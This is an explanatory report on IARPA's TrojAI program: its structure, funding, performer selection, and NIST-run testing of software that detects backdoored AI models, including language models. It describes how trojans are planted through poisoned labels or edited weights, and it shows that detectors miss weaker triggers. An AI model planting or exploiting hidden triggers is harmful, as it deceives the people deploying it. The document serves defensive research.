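# IARPA's TrojAI program: structure, phases, funding and performer selection

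## What TrojAI set out to do and who ran it

TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) was a US intelligence research program that paid outside teams to detect backdoors hidden in trained AI models, and later also to remove them. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) planned it to last two years. Research began in 2020, IARPA extended the program in 2022, and the research teams finished in December 2024. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, came out in 2026.

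### IARPA and its program managers

IARPA is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It opened in 2007, modeled on DARPA, the Defense Department's older research agency, and has since started about 90 programs, according to IARPA's *Our Programs*. It funds high-risk research that the intelligence agencies may later use. According to IARPA's *About Us*, it has no operational mission and does not deploy technology itself. Handing results to an agency that will use them is a separate step, which IARPA calls transition.

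Outside scientists do most of the research. In slides on its method, IARPA lists open competition, contracts and grants to people in universities and companies, independent testing, and programs that run for three to five years. TrojAI was planned to be shorter, at two years. Stacey Dixon, then IARPA's director, also said it would run for about two years at a conference in April 2019, according to Federal News Network's *IARPA working on ways to protect AI training data from malicious tampering* (2019).

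IARPA hires each program's manager for a limited term. ODNI's *Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity* says the office "will not start a program without a good idea and an exceptional program manager". Candidates pitch a program by answering the Heilmeier questions, named after the engineer George Heilmeier. They describe the problem in plain language and explain how people handle it today, what IARPA could add and what that would cost. Once hired, the manager sets the goals, test criteria and milestones, and handles procurement and money, according to IARPA's *Our Program Managers*.

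Program managers serve terms of three to five years, about as long as a program lasts. Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps* reported in 2016 that managers therefore inherit programs from people who have left, and expect somebody else to finish the ones they start. This turnover is meant to keep managers from funding favorite projects that no longer make progress. A former director called these "pet rocks" and used to warn managers against them. Heavy spending on tests serves the same purpose. Jason Matheny, the director in 2016, put testing at about a quarter of a program's budget, or around $2.5 million a year for a typical unclassified program, which implies a total budget of roughly $10 million a year. He also estimated that about a fifth of IARPA's programs ended without a solution, and thought that a failure rate of only 10% would mean the office was picking problems that were too easy.

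TrojAI used a public call for research proposals. IARPA has since added other ways of working with industry. In April 2026 it launched five AI research programs under a framework called the Emerging Technology Accelerator, and in July it announced an online marketplace to connect companies with the intelligence agencies, as Edwards (2026) reported in *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement*.

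### What a trojan is

That call was the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019). A broad agency announcement states a problem, and applicants propose their own methods for solving it. This one opened with an example in which an AI learns from labeled pictures to recognize traffic signs. Somebody with access to the training data adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labeled "speed limit sign". The trained AI still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, but if a self-driving car relies on it, an attacker can make the car run a stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on it.

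The hidden behavior is the trojan, or backdoor, and the yellow square is its trigger. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the AI's owners would find it by accident during testing. Without the trigger, the AI should behave normally. The attacker also needs some control over when the trigger appears. They can place it by hand, as with the sticky note, or choose something that occurs naturally at times they can predict. On its program page, IARPA gives the example of an AI that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing, with a trojan that makes it treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

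Besides mislabeling training data, an attacker can plant a trojan by editing the model's weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) or by adding correctly labeled training examples whose content has the same effect. TrojAI's definition covers all of these methods because it depends only on the result, which is an AI that behaves correctly except when a specific trigger is present.

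The definition excludes data poisoning in the broad sense, where an attacker corrupts the training data to make an AI generally worse. (IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), however, uses "data poisoning" as another name for trojan attacks.) It also excludes adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool an AI through errors nobody planted, but these were harder to keep out. The U.S. Army Research Office expected some to turn up as false alarms, because an accidental weakness can produce the same mistake as a planted one. It hoped to make them less common by training the test models defensively and requiring triggers to be large and robust. At the end of the program, Reese and colleagues concluded that such "natural Trojans" do make it harder to tell a flawed model from an attacked one.

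### A buyer with a finished model

The program assumed a customer that had received a complete AI from a vendor or an open repository and had to decide whether to deploy it. The customer could inspect the model's structure, weights and code, and run it on inputs of its choice. It might have a few ordinary examples of the data the model was meant to handle, but it would not have the training data, the training logs, a known clean copy for comparison or any input that contained the trigger.

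The more obvious defenses, which come earlier, are to secure and clean the training data and to protect the trained model from tampering. The U.S. Army Research Office and IARPA thought these impractical for many users. Training sets can hold a billion items gathered from the public, too many to clean or monitor. Many AIs begin as somebody else's published model, which the new owner modifies a little for a different use (transfer learning), and a trojan can survive the modification. Often the user has done no training at all. Kiran Karra, a research engineer at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, one of the program's testers, said in a 2020 press release from the lab that the best AIs cost so much to train that people often buy them pretrained. Karra added that even those who train their own typically use some data from elsewhere.

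Cleaning data therefore protects a buyer only if every supplier up the chain has done it properly, which the buyer cannot check. The case for funding inspection of the finished model is that, if it works, it would catch problems introduced anywhere upstream.

The same assumption ruled out most of the detection methods published by early 2019. Some looked for unusual clusters in the training data, which this buyer does not have. Others checked whether a given input carried a trigger, so they could only work if the buyer had an input containing one. A third group searched for small changes to an image's pixels that would flip the AI's answer. This was closer to what the program needed, but it had so far dealt only with triggers at a fixed position in the image, whereas a sticky note can appear in different places, at an angle or in poor light. IARPA wanted software that would take in a finished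 AI and, with no human involved, return the probability that it contained a trojan.

Inspecting a model this way requires its weights, so it offers little to a customer who only reaches the model through a vendor's online service. An organization that trains its own models can also check its training data, but TrojAI did not fund that work. The planned tests were also easier in one respect than checking a purchased model. Someone with a single suspect model has no comparable collection to learn from, but for the first tests the government would publish about 1,000 example AIs, labeled as clean or trojaned and made by the same process as the hidden test models.

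Reese and colleagues still defended the choice in 2026. They argued that many organizations acquire models from third parties with little or no view of the training, and that work on finished models also teaches researchers something about how those models operate inside. But they did not consider inspection alone enough, and they advised organizations that deploy AI to combine several safeguards, including careful data sourcing and checks on where a model came from.

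### Who did what

IARPA set the program's direction, and the Army handled the solicitation and the awards. This arrangement seems to have been made late. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA seeks industry input on TrojAI BAA* shows that the draft IARPA posted in December 2018 had IARPA's own solicitation number, IARPA-BAA-19-03. Five months later, the final version appeared under an Army number, W911NF-19-S-0012. The Army Research Office, which funds basic research, had its own program manager for the effort, Cliff Wang. A division of the Army Contracting Command in North Carolina issued the call and could make awards on the research office's behalf. IARPA planned to discuss research with the funded teams over a shared Slack workspace and a mailing list, and kept contracting matters out of those channels.

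The 2019 plan treated the performers, the organizations that did the research, as a single "performer team" whose members would share code and ideas and would not compete. By November 2024, Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International held the main awards, according to IARPA's fact sheet *TrojAI* (2024).

A separate test-and-evaluation team built the AI models for the tests. It ran the performers' software on its own machines, against models the performers never saw, so no performer scored its own software. By the end of the program, four institutions shared this work, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which hosted the public leaderboard.

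Jeff Alstott was the first program manager. On December 18, 2020, IARPA's website still listed Alstott as manager of TrojAI and two other programs. Alstott later held posts at the National Security Council and the White House science office and then moved to the research institute RAND, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025). The last program manager was Kristopher Reese, whom IARPA quoted in that role on February 7, 2024, and who is the final report's first author.

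IARPA does not appear to have said publicly when Alstott left, when Reese arrived, or whether a third person ran TrojAI in between. Reese took over at some point in the 38 months between those two web pages. The 2022 extension falls inside that window, so it could have been Alstott's decision, Reese's or somebody else's.

### Phases, stages and rounds

Public accounts of TrojAI use three words for its parts, and often mix them up.

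TrojAI was funded in two phases, the original effort from 2020 and the extension from 2022. The 2019 plan had only a base year and an option year, a second year that the government could choose to fund. The later term "Phase 2" appears in Boston University's *IARPA TrojAI Phase 2*, an October 2022 notice in which a research group announced its selection with SRI International and Stony Brook University.

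The 2019 announcement planned stages of increasing difficulty. The U.S. Army Research Office sketched six possible stages, the first with AIs that sort images into five classes and the last with AIs that classify text. Each stage had a target score, and the next could begin once the performers reached it. There could be one stage or many, depending on how fast the performers progressed.

The stages belong to the 2019 plan, while the rounds are tests that the test-and-evaluation team actually held. Each round had its own set of AI models, a leaderboard and a name such as image-classification-jun2020. Reese and colleagues divide the rounds into detection and mitigation, where mitigation means removing or weakening a trojan while keeping the model useful.

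The 2019 announcement mistakenly uses "round" where the context calls for "stage". Equating the second phase with mitigation is more misleading, because that phase also extended detection to several more kinds of AI, according to the final report. SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, an interview with Reese, describes the phase as focused on resolving weaknesses in models.

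Sources also differ on the start date. IARPA's 2024 article gives the launch year as 2019, the year of the solicitation, while the final report puts the official start in 2020. The 2015 date in IARPA's list of past programs must be a mistake, since the draft announcement came out only at the end of 2018.

### Timeline

- **December 7, 2018:** IARPA posts a draft announcement and asks industry for comments.
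- **February 2019:** IARPA presents the program to potential applicants at a proposers' day.
- **May 2, 2019:** The Army's contracting office issues the final announcement.
- **2020:** The program officially starts.
- **2022:** IARPA extends the program into a second phase.
- **Late 2024:** The last rounds take place, and the performers finish their work in December.
- **January 23, 2026:** Date of the final report.

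## How performers were chosen and paid

IARPA asked for comments on its draft announcement by January 4, 2019, four weeks after posting it. It said it would consider all of them but, as Intelligence Community News reported, did not expect to publish replies. Companies and universities that objected to part of the plan would have to wait for the final version to see whether it had changed. The draft was probably more useful as advance notice, because anyone who read it had almost five months to find partners and try out ideas, while an applicant who first heard of TrojAI on May 2 had 29 days to submit something.

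The proposers' day fell between the two, on February 26. TrojAI shared the one-day conference, held in the Washington area, with SAILS, an IARPA program on stopping AI models from leaking their private training data. People could also listen by phone and email questions, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA announces Proposers’ Day for SAILS, TrojAI* (2019), so small research groups could take part without paying for travel.

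### Concept papers

Applicants first had to send a concept paper, due May 31. The U.S. Army Research Office allowed six pages: a cover, three pages on the science, one on the people and one with a rough budget. References could go on extra pages. A government panel would rank the papers and, on June 10, invite the best applicants to write full proposals. Only invited applicants could submit one.

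This step mainly saved applicants work. The government does not pay applicants to write proposals, and a full TrojAI proposal took a lot of work. The technical part alone could run to 20 pages. Applicants also had to supply a biography of up to three pages for each investigator, a budget for each year, a second budget broken down by research task, and a list of all other funding that the main researchers held or had applied for. A team with a weak idea could be turned down after writing only six pages, but it would not be told why, because only invited applicants received feedback.

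Each invited applicant would receive the others' contact details and concept papers, without the budget pages, so that groups with related ideas could combine before the July deadline. This meant that a group that preferred to stay separate would also reveal its approach to its rivals, who would have about six weeks to improve their own proposals. The announcement reduced this risk by telling applicants to keep proprietary data out of the concept papers, but the three-page papers still had to explain what was new about the idea. It is unclear whether any of the eventual partnerships began with this exchange.

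### Full proposals

Invited applicants had 45 days, until July 25, to submit proposals. Teams that wanted a grant had to apply through Grants.gov, the government's grants website, where registration could take up to four weeks. A new user that registered only after being invited might therefore have had less than half the period left. Teams that wanted a contract could email their proposals.

The technical part of each proposal had to describe the approach, its main difficulties and how the team would manage the work. Early results were optional, and negative ones were welcome. All the research had to be unclassified.

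The Army planned to email the winners around September 1, 2019, but the email did not authorize them to start spending. Specialists would first review the budget and paperwork with each winner, and the government owed nothing until one of its contracting or grants officers signed the award.

The later steps seem to have taken longer than the early ones. The program started in 2020, and the only dated announcement of a first-phase award is from September 24 of that year, when the contractor Perspecta said that its research arm, Perspecta Labs (now Peraton Labs), had received one. The notice, on the Peraton Labs website, came more than a year after the planned selection date. Companies sometimes announce awards well after signing them, so the real delay could have been much shorter.

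### Merit and fit

A panel of government scientists would review the full proposals against three criteria. The first, scientific and technical merit, counted most. It covered the originality of the approach and its chances of meeting the program's targets, including whether the applicants had identified the main risks and planned for them. The second and third criteria had equal weight. The second covered the experience of the researchers and their institution, and whether the key people had committed enough time. The third was whether the costs were realistic, meaning that the budgeted staff, computing and travel matched the work, so an unrealistically low bid could hurt an applicant. The panel would ignore any offer to share the cost.

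The announcement is less clear about how the government would use these reviews to choose the winners. Its section on review says the panel would judge each proposal on its own merit and relevance "rather than against other proposals for research in the same general area". But its description of the performer team says selection would depend on how the winners' contributions "come together as a whole to meet program goals".

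These two rules can lead to different selections. If two groups submit equally good proposals for nearly the same detection method, both deserve funding when judged separately, but the second adds little to a team that already has the first. A proposal can also be more valuable as part of a team than alone. The announcement invited proposals for supporting technology that would not detect trojans itself but would improve other performers' detectors. The value of such a proposal is hard to judge without knowing who else will be funded.

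The passages fit together most naturally if the scientists first rate each proposal alone and officials then assemble a team from the good ones. The government had reserved the right to fund all, some or none of the proposals, which would allow this. However, the announcement never describes a second step, and its criteria do not include fit. Applicants couldn't know how much fit would count or who would judge it. But they had the other invited applicants' concept papers, so they could see where their own plans overlapped.

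Anyone drafting a similar call could fix this with a sentence or two saying that fit matters, at what point, and who decides.

### The single performer team

The 2019 plan included a weekly call with program management, in addition to the shared Slack workspace and mailing list, to help the winners work as one non-competing team. They would also meet every six months for a two-day workshop, held alternately in the Washington area and alongside a major machine learning conference. IARPA and Army staff would visit each performer up to twice a year. Performers would regularly publish their code, preferably under a license that let anyone reuse it, so teams could build on each other's detectors without negotiating for them.

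The announcement also included a promise to make the Slack and mailing-list records public after the program. These records would help people judge how well the single-team model worked. IARPA's program page now links to the leaderboard, the test data, the documentation and the final report, but not to the records.

The program appears more competitive in later sources than in the plan. NIST's public leaderboard ranked the teams, and Reese and colleagues refer to the program's "competitive rounds". Their final report mostly describes the detection methods institution by institution, and its work on combining several detectors into one is in the test-and-evaluation team's analysis chapter. The performers may still have shared a lot informally, which a final report would be unlikely to record.

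The awards also gave teams some reason to focus on their own results. Each performer had a separate award, and its second year depended on satisfactory performance. In principle every team could pass, so a team would not lose its funding by helping another. Helping is riskier if teams expect a later selection in which only some of them continue.

### Types of award

The Army could use three kinds of award, and it kept the right to choose among them.

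- A **procurement contract** buys something for the government's own use. It comes under federal purchasing rules, and the holder can earn a profit.
- A **grant** supports work that serves a public purpose. The government does not expect to be much involved, and the recipient cannot take a fee or profit.
- A **cooperative agreement** resembles a grant, also without profit, except that the government expects to take a substantial part in the work.

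An ordinary grant would have been an odd fit for TrojAI because of the weekly calls, site visits and constant testing. A university might still prefer a grant or cooperative agreement to a contract, since the purchasing rules were written largely for companies.

Under the announcement, universities and nonprofit research organizations would normally own the equipment they bought with the award. Companies were expected to have the necessary facilities already, though the government could make exceptions. This could make a real difference to a university lab because the program needed a lot of computing.

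Every proposal had to cover 24 months, but the government committed to funding only the first 12. It would fund the second year, an option, only if a team's performance was satisfactory and money was available. This gives the program manager an easy way to stop failing work. The applicant carries the risk, for example when a professor hires a postdoctoral researcher for two years with only one year of money secured. The Army Research Office tried to reassure applicants by saying it expected the winners to stay for both years.

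### Who could apply

Universities, nonprofits and companies of any size could apply, and the announcement explicitly included foreign universities. No applicant had to contribute its own money.

The main restriction was on federally funded research and development centers, which universities, companies or nonprofits run for the government with long-term federal funding. These centers could not take part, even as subcontractors, unless they showed that the private sector could not do the work and produced a letter from their government sponsor citing the authority that allowed them to compete. Government laboratories faced similar limits. These rules are meant to stop publicly funded institutions from taking work that others could do.

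Such centers still took part in TrojAI as testers. The Software Engineering Institute, which Carnegie Mellon University runs for the Defense Department, and Sandia National Laboratories worked on the test-and-evaluation team.

### How much money

The announcement gives no budget for the program and no minimum or maximum for an award. The only indication of size is in the instructions for the concept paper's budget page, where the Army Research Office says it expects all the awards together to support 8 to 10 senior researchers at 20% of their time, and 16 to 20 graduate students or postdocs, each year.

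At 20% of their time, 8 to 10 senior people equal 1.6 to 2 full-time posts. The announcement doesn't specify how much time the students and postdocs would spend on TrojAI. If they worked on it full-time, the total would be about 18 to 22 full-time posts, and the junior researchers would do roughly nine-tenths of the work. If the staff were divided evenly among four teams, each would have two or three senior people working one day a week and four or five junior researchers, which is closer to an academic research group than to a large engineering effort.

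These numbers can't be reliably converted into dollars, because salaries and overhead differ widely between a university and a defense contractor, and the budgets also had to cover computing and travel. The numbers also exclude the test-and-evaluation team, which had its own funding, and everything after the first two years. Jason Matheny's 2016 remarks imply $10 million a year for a typical IARPA program, but TrojAI's budget may have been different.

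No dollar figure has turned up for the program as a whole, for any single award, or for the changes that paid for the extension. The known announcements of individual awards, which include Perspecta's, WashingtonExec's *Perspecta Labs to Conduct Advanced AI Research* (2020) and notices from two of the universities, don't give one. A notice on the same page as Perspecta's announcement gives a value of $1 million over 18 months, but for a different award, from DARPA.

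*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) acknowledges support from IARPA under contract W911NF20C0034. The first six characters identify the Army contracting office that issued the announcement. The next three indicate a procurement contract from fiscal year 2020 (October 2019 to September 2020). So at least one performer worked under a contract rather than a grant, and the office assigned the number between one and thirteen months after the planned selection date. A search for this number in the federal spending database might show the contract's value.

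The final report lists 33 authors from the performer teams and 36 from the test-and-evaluation team. Authorship is a poor measure of spending, especially as the testers were still working on the report after the performers had finished. But the counts suggest that building and running the tests took a lot of people, which somebody planning a similar program from the announcement's staffing figures alone would miss.

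### The four teams

The table shows the university partners of the four organizations that held the main awards, and how many of the final report's authors came from each team.

| Prime performer | University partners | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | University of California, San Diego; University of Maryland, Baltimore County | 9 |
| International Computer Science Institute | None | 2 |
| Peraton (through Peraton Labs, formerly Perspecta Labs) | Purdue; University of Massachusetts; Indiana University Bloomington | 11 |
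| SRI International | Boston University; Stony Brook University | 11 |

Arm designs computer chips, and Peraton is a national security contractor that bought Perspecta in 2021. The International Computer Science Institute, in Berkeley, and SRI International are nonprofit research institutes. SIGNAL Media gives the third team's leader as "Strategic Resources Inc.", a mistaken expansion of SRI. IARPA's 2024 fact sheet and the final report both name SRI International as the leader.

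Universities could apply for a main award, but none held one. Still, 26 of the 33 performer authors worked at universities, and the Arm and Peraton teams each had only one author from the lead company. This fits the 2019 expectation that students and postdocs would do most of the work. Whatever research Arm and Peraton did themselves, they also connected the government with several academic groups. Under this arrangement, the government doesn't need to make a separate award to each university, and an organization used to federal contracts handles the paperwork. But some money goes to managing subcontracts, and the program manager has no direct contract with many of the researchers.

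University announcements do not always distinguish prime contracts from subcontracts. UMBC's *Prof. Tim Oates Receives IARPA Contract under TrojAI Program* reports that Oates, a computer scientist there, received an IARPA contract while "working with ARM Research". This was most likely a subcontract, since IARPA lists Arm but not UMBC as a prime performer and the final report puts Oates in Arm's team.

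### Whether any teams were dropped

SIGNAL's article calls these four the "final teams", which could mean there were once others. Boston University's 2022 notice also describes its team as "selected" for the second phase, which suggests that the government chose which teams to keep when it extended the program, rather than renewing every award.

Neither phrase shows that anyone lost funding. "Final" may just mean the teams in place at the end, and the government could have reviewed four teams and kept all four. A list of the teams funded in 2020 would settle the question, but none has been found. Perspecta Labs was certainly funded that year, but the dated evidence for the other three teams is from later, so one or more of them could have joined in 2022.

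*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions* came out in November 2024, two years into the second phase, but credits a contract whose number dates it to fiscal 2020. The Army may therefore have extended existing contracts instead of holding a new open competition. The evidence is weak, though, because the paper could be reporting work from the first phase.

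## How the performers' software was tested

The test-and-evaluation team planted trojans in thousands of AI models, kept secret which ones it had altered, and ran the performers' software to see whether it could identify them.

### The testers

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, is the only government agency among the four testing partners that IARPA lists. It specializes in measurement. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) is a division of the university that works mainly for the Defense Department and other federal agencies. Sandia National Laboratories and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute are federally funded research centers. The Energy Department owns Sandia, but a subsidiary of Honeywell runs it.

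NIST operated the test machines and trained many of the models. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes TrojAI as a collaboration between NIST, IARPA and APL, so the other two testers, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia, may have joined later. APL already had some practice at planting trojans. Its research manager Mike Wolmetz said a colleague took only hours to make a vision model label anyone wearing a certain trigger as a teddy bear (Johns Hopkins APL, *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI*). During the program, APL studied why detectors raised false alarms on clean models, and the Software Engineering Institute tested detectors on weak trojans. Sandia's role is less clear. Seven of its researchers are among the final report's authors, but Reese and colleagues credit the experiments on the performers' detectors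 to the other three institutions.

Separate groups built and tested the software because a team that knows the test models can fit its software to them, even unintentionally. The scores could also affect when the program moved to harder problems and whether a team kept its funding. The U.S. Army Research Office excluded developing new trojan attacks from the performers' work, so the performers did not choose the attacks used to test their detectors.

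The testers, on the other hand, could learn a lot about the detectors. NIST's *License* allows its staff to experiment on submitted software and use the results to design later rounds. If scores fell from one round to the next, it may have been because the testers had found a weakness and targeted it.

### One submission from start to finish

A team packaged its detector as a container, a single file holding the program and all the software it needs. The team then uploaded the file to Google Drive and shared it with NIST. For security, NIST's server accepted no incoming connections, so it checked the drive for new files about every ten minutes and added them to a queue.

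NIST's *System Architecture* describes two queues. The first was for debugging and ran the detector on a few public models, stopping after 30 minutes. The second was the official test on secret models, with a limit of 36 hours, compared with 24 in the 2019 plan.

For the official test, the server copied the container into a virtual machine (an isolated computer simulated in software) with no internet access. It restarted the detector for each model, so the detector could not learn from the rest of the test set. In the first rounds, the detector received the model and a few ordinary example images, and had to return the probability that the model contained a trojan. If it crashed or ran out of time, NIST entered 0.5 for each missing answer, according to NIST's *Submission*. NIST also suppressed the messages the detector printed as it ran, since a team could have used them to extract details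 of the secret models.

NIST did not review the submitted code before running it. It ran the code in isolation, which limited what a malicious program could do, and each team had to name a contact at its institution.

The average score then appeared on the public leaderboard. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, whereas the 2019 plan had called for weekly tests. From round 9, in 2022, NIST also required detectors to expose their adjustable settings and be able to retrain themselves on a new set of models. These requirements were meant to leave the government with software that others could use after the program. Teams could skip these checks while experimenting, but only submissions that passed them counted as official results.

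Outsiders could also submit software. NIST's *Spotlight* (2023) invited anyone to take part and reported that more than 14,000 models had been released so far. Reese and colleagues write that they had hoped for more involvement from the research community, although researchers around the world did use the data.

### What the rules excluded

Take-home testing, in which NIST would have sent the test models to the teams and asked for their answers, would have avoided most of this engineering. Research code often needs its author to keep it running, and fixing a crash on someone else's machine took repeated uploads and waits. But a team testing at home could have studied a difficult model by hand, and IARPA wanted software that works without an expert. People examining a model's inputs and outputs might also have worked out how the testers made their trojans.

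The 2019 rules excluded human judgment only during the test. A team could use it while developing a detector, for example by having people label cases for the software to learn from.

The rules also excluded brute-force search, where software adds every possible trigger to an ordinary input and checks whether the model's answer changes. The Army Research Office planned to make this impractical by allowing a huge range of triggers and limiting the running time. Teams could bring in public data sets, but the testers had to approve them and would reject any that amounted to a search done in advance. The software could use clues from the model to narrow the search. Trigger inversion, which reconstructs a likely trigger by working backward from the model's behavior, works roughly this way. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the program's most successful approach.

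Detectors were not supposed to inspect the training data or training logs, since the program's imagined buyer would have neither. NIST later relaxed this rule, and by round 10 it gave detectors the original clean data set, from before the testers inserted triggers. Detectors still couldn't look for the poisoned examples, but they had more information than the buyer described in 2019 would have.

### Training, test and holdout models

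The testers divided the models in most rounds into three sets. They published the training set, with labels, so teams could develop their detectors. They kept the test set on NIST's machines and used it for the leaderboard. The holdout set was also secret, and teams did not get regular scores on it. The first round had 1,000 training models and 100 in each of the other sets, but later rounds usually had far fewer training models.

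The holdout set was needed because teams can learn about the test models from their leaderboard scores. A team that submits twice a day and keeps every change that raises its score will gradually fit its detector to those models without seeing them. Its score should then be clearly worse on the holdout set.

By the end, the three sets contained 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned. The testers had trained another 28,235 that they didn't use, because the models were either spares or less accurate than required. Large language models were especially hard to produce in quantity. The April 2024 language-model round had only 12 training models, 12 test models and no holdout set.

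### The score and its target

The 2019 announcement specified the log score, or cross entropy. For each model, the penalty is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. The final score is the average penalty, so lower is better. The advantage of the log score is that a team gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

The target for each stage was half the score of an uninformed guess. If half the models contain trojans, a detector that always answers 50% scores −ln(0.5), or 0.693, so the target was 0.347. If only 2% contain trojans, the best uninformed answer is 2% for every model. That answer scores 3.912 on each trojaned model and 0.020 on each clean one, an average of 0.098, so the target was 0.049.

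The second target is much harder to reach. A detector that is equally confident about every model, and states that confidence accurately, would pass the first target if it were right about 89% of the time, but would need to be right about 99.2% of the time to pass the second. Calling every model clean would already be right 98% of the time.

The score also depends heavily on the detector's stated confidence. The table shows the effect of different confidence levels for a detector that is right on 95 of 100 models, on an even split.

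| Stated confidence | Penalty when right | Penalty when wrong | Average | Target of 0.347 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.288 | 1.386 | 0.343 | Passes |
| 95% | 0.051 | 2.996 | 0.199 | Passes |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.240 | Passes |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 9.210 | 0.461 | Fails |

All four versions make the same five mistakes. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% barely reduces the penalty on the 95 correct answers but doubles it on the five wrong ones. At 100%, a single mistake makes the score infinite.

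### From cross entropy to ROC-AUC

Early detectors often classified models correctly at a 50% threshold but gave poor probabilities. Teams therefore spent a lot of time on calibration, which means adjusting the stated probabilities until they match how often the detector is right. They also learned to clip the probabilities, for example by lowering anything above 99% to 99% and raising anything below 1% to 1%. In the table, clipping would make the failing detector pass without making it any better at finding trojans.

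The leaderboard also showed other scores. For round 3, Kulp-McDowall, a technical adviser at IARPA, announced the addition of the Brier score, which uses squared errors, so the penalty for a mistake is never more than 1. But the target applied to cross entropy, and teams paid less attention to the other scores.

The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure. This is the chance that a detector gives a random trojaned model a higher probability than a random clean one. It depends only on the order of the answers, so neither calibration nor moderate clipping makes much difference. (In their closing chapter, Reese and colleagues describe the change slightly differently, as a move to using both scores.)

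ROC-AUC was better for comparing research methods, but it no longer measured everything IARPA had asked for. If a detector divided all its probabilities by ten, its ROC-AUC would stay the same, even though it would never rate any model above 10%. A buyer with one suspect model has nothing to rank it against, so they need a probability they can trust, or at least a threshold above which to reject the model. The program could have kept the log score as a second requirement and had the testers calibrate every detector in the same way before scoring it.

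### Overfitting to a round

NIST's testing team reported the first holdout results in August 2020, in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020). Five submissions had met the target on the test set. On the holdout set, three of them passed again, with scores of 0.225, 0.233 and 0.281, and two failed, with 0.399 and 0.414. The team concluded that the participants as a group had not overfitted.

Chance could explain much of the difference. With only 100 models, the two failing scores had margins of error of more than 0.12, so the target was within the margin of error for both. The best submission's score improved from 0.328 on the test set to 0.225 on the holdout set, also partly by luck.

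NIST later examined three groups' submissions to round 4, the last of the original image-classification rounds. The submissions often scored much better on the public training models than on the secret ones, which is ordinary overfitting. But they scored about as well on the holdout set as on the test set, so the frequent submissions do not seem to have caused much overfitting to the test set.

Detectors had more trouble with models from other rounds. NIST ran the detectors submitted to each of rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two. All three rounds involved image classification and took place within about six months, but a detector from Arm and the University of California, San Diego that did well in round 3 did poorly in rounds 2 and 4. Some round 4 detectors from a group at Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers also worked well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3. NIST's *Results*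 warns that a leaderboard score indicates how good a detector is only on the data set used, not in general.

### False alarms

APL looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had flagged as trojaned. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. Since different detectors misclassified the same models, the models were probably unusual. APL suspected that they had learned accidental shortcuts that look like planted triggers.

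It then checked whether these models had anything else in common. In round 4, the only clear difference was in adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately misleading inputs to make it more robust. The misjudged models had most often received the strongest version. The testers had used adversarial training partly to prevent false alarms, so it may sometimes have had the opposite effect. But this pattern comes from only six models, and many others with strong adversarial training caused no such problem.

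False alarms would matter more outside the tests, where trojans are presumably rare. If a detector caught 95% of trojaned models and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, 5% of its alarms would be false when half the models contained trojans. Among 1,000 models of which 20 contained trojans, it would flag 19 of the 20 and 49 clean ones, so 72% of its alarms would be false. Its ROC-AUC would be the same in both cases. The 2019 plan included possible stages with only 2% trojaned models, which would have exposed this problem, but over the whole program about half the models contained trojans.

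### Weak trojans

The testers normally used a trojaned model only if its trigger worked reliably. In the April 2024 language-model round, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. But an attacker who can try repeatedly, or whose target has many users, may be satisfied with a much lower success rate. A weaker trojan also needs fewer poisoned training examples, which makes it harder to notice.

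Four detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 in the April 2024 round. The Software Engineering Institute reran them on 12 models that NIST had trained but rejected, which had lower attack success rates. The results varied a lot, and the worst detector fell to about chance.

The result was more encouraging for an earlier question-answering round, from August 2023, for which the institute reran every submission made through March 2024. The weak trojans mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure of strength where the official ones had to exceed 0.75, yet the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

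The language-model result shows that a detector can get a perfect leaderboard score and still be nearly useless against a slightly different attack. The two results don't show that detectors generally miss weak trojans, because the second is based on many more submissions and the perfect scores in the first came from only 12 test models. Both experiments also used rejected models, which NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* warns may be poorly trained, rather than trojans designed to be weak, so a deliberate attacker might do better.

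### Combining detectors from several teams

NIST also tested whether detectors work better together. It combined their outputs with a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It trained the forest on the test-set results and scored it on the holdout set.

| Detectors combined | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible detectors | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| A small selection from several teams | 0.149 | 0.218 |
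| Best single-team combination | 0.233 | 0.280 |

These are cross-entropy scores, so lower is better. The mixed combinations won even when they had no more members than the single-team ones. In round 3, five detectors from three teams beat nine from one team, and in round 6, four detectors from two teams beat four from one. Reese and colleagues conclude that having several teams was crucial to the program's success. This supports the 2019 idea of performers who complement each other, although here the testers combined the detectors.

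A separate NIST study of rounds 1 to 9 used two other statistical methods to combine detectors. In five of the nine rounds, at least one combination beat the best single detector on the holdout set. One combination's score in round 2 went from 0.267 on the test set to 0.716 on the holdout set, which is worse than answering 50% every time. On average, scores changed between the two sets by 51% with one method and 60% with the other, compared with 14% for the best single detectors. NIST concluded that, for now, a single detector was the more reliable choice.

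The study suggests that combining detectors fails when they are too similar and repeat each other's mistakes. Its figures support this only weakly, because the detectors agreed with each other more in round 7, where combining them worked well, than in round 8, where it failed.

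## How a two-year plan became two phases

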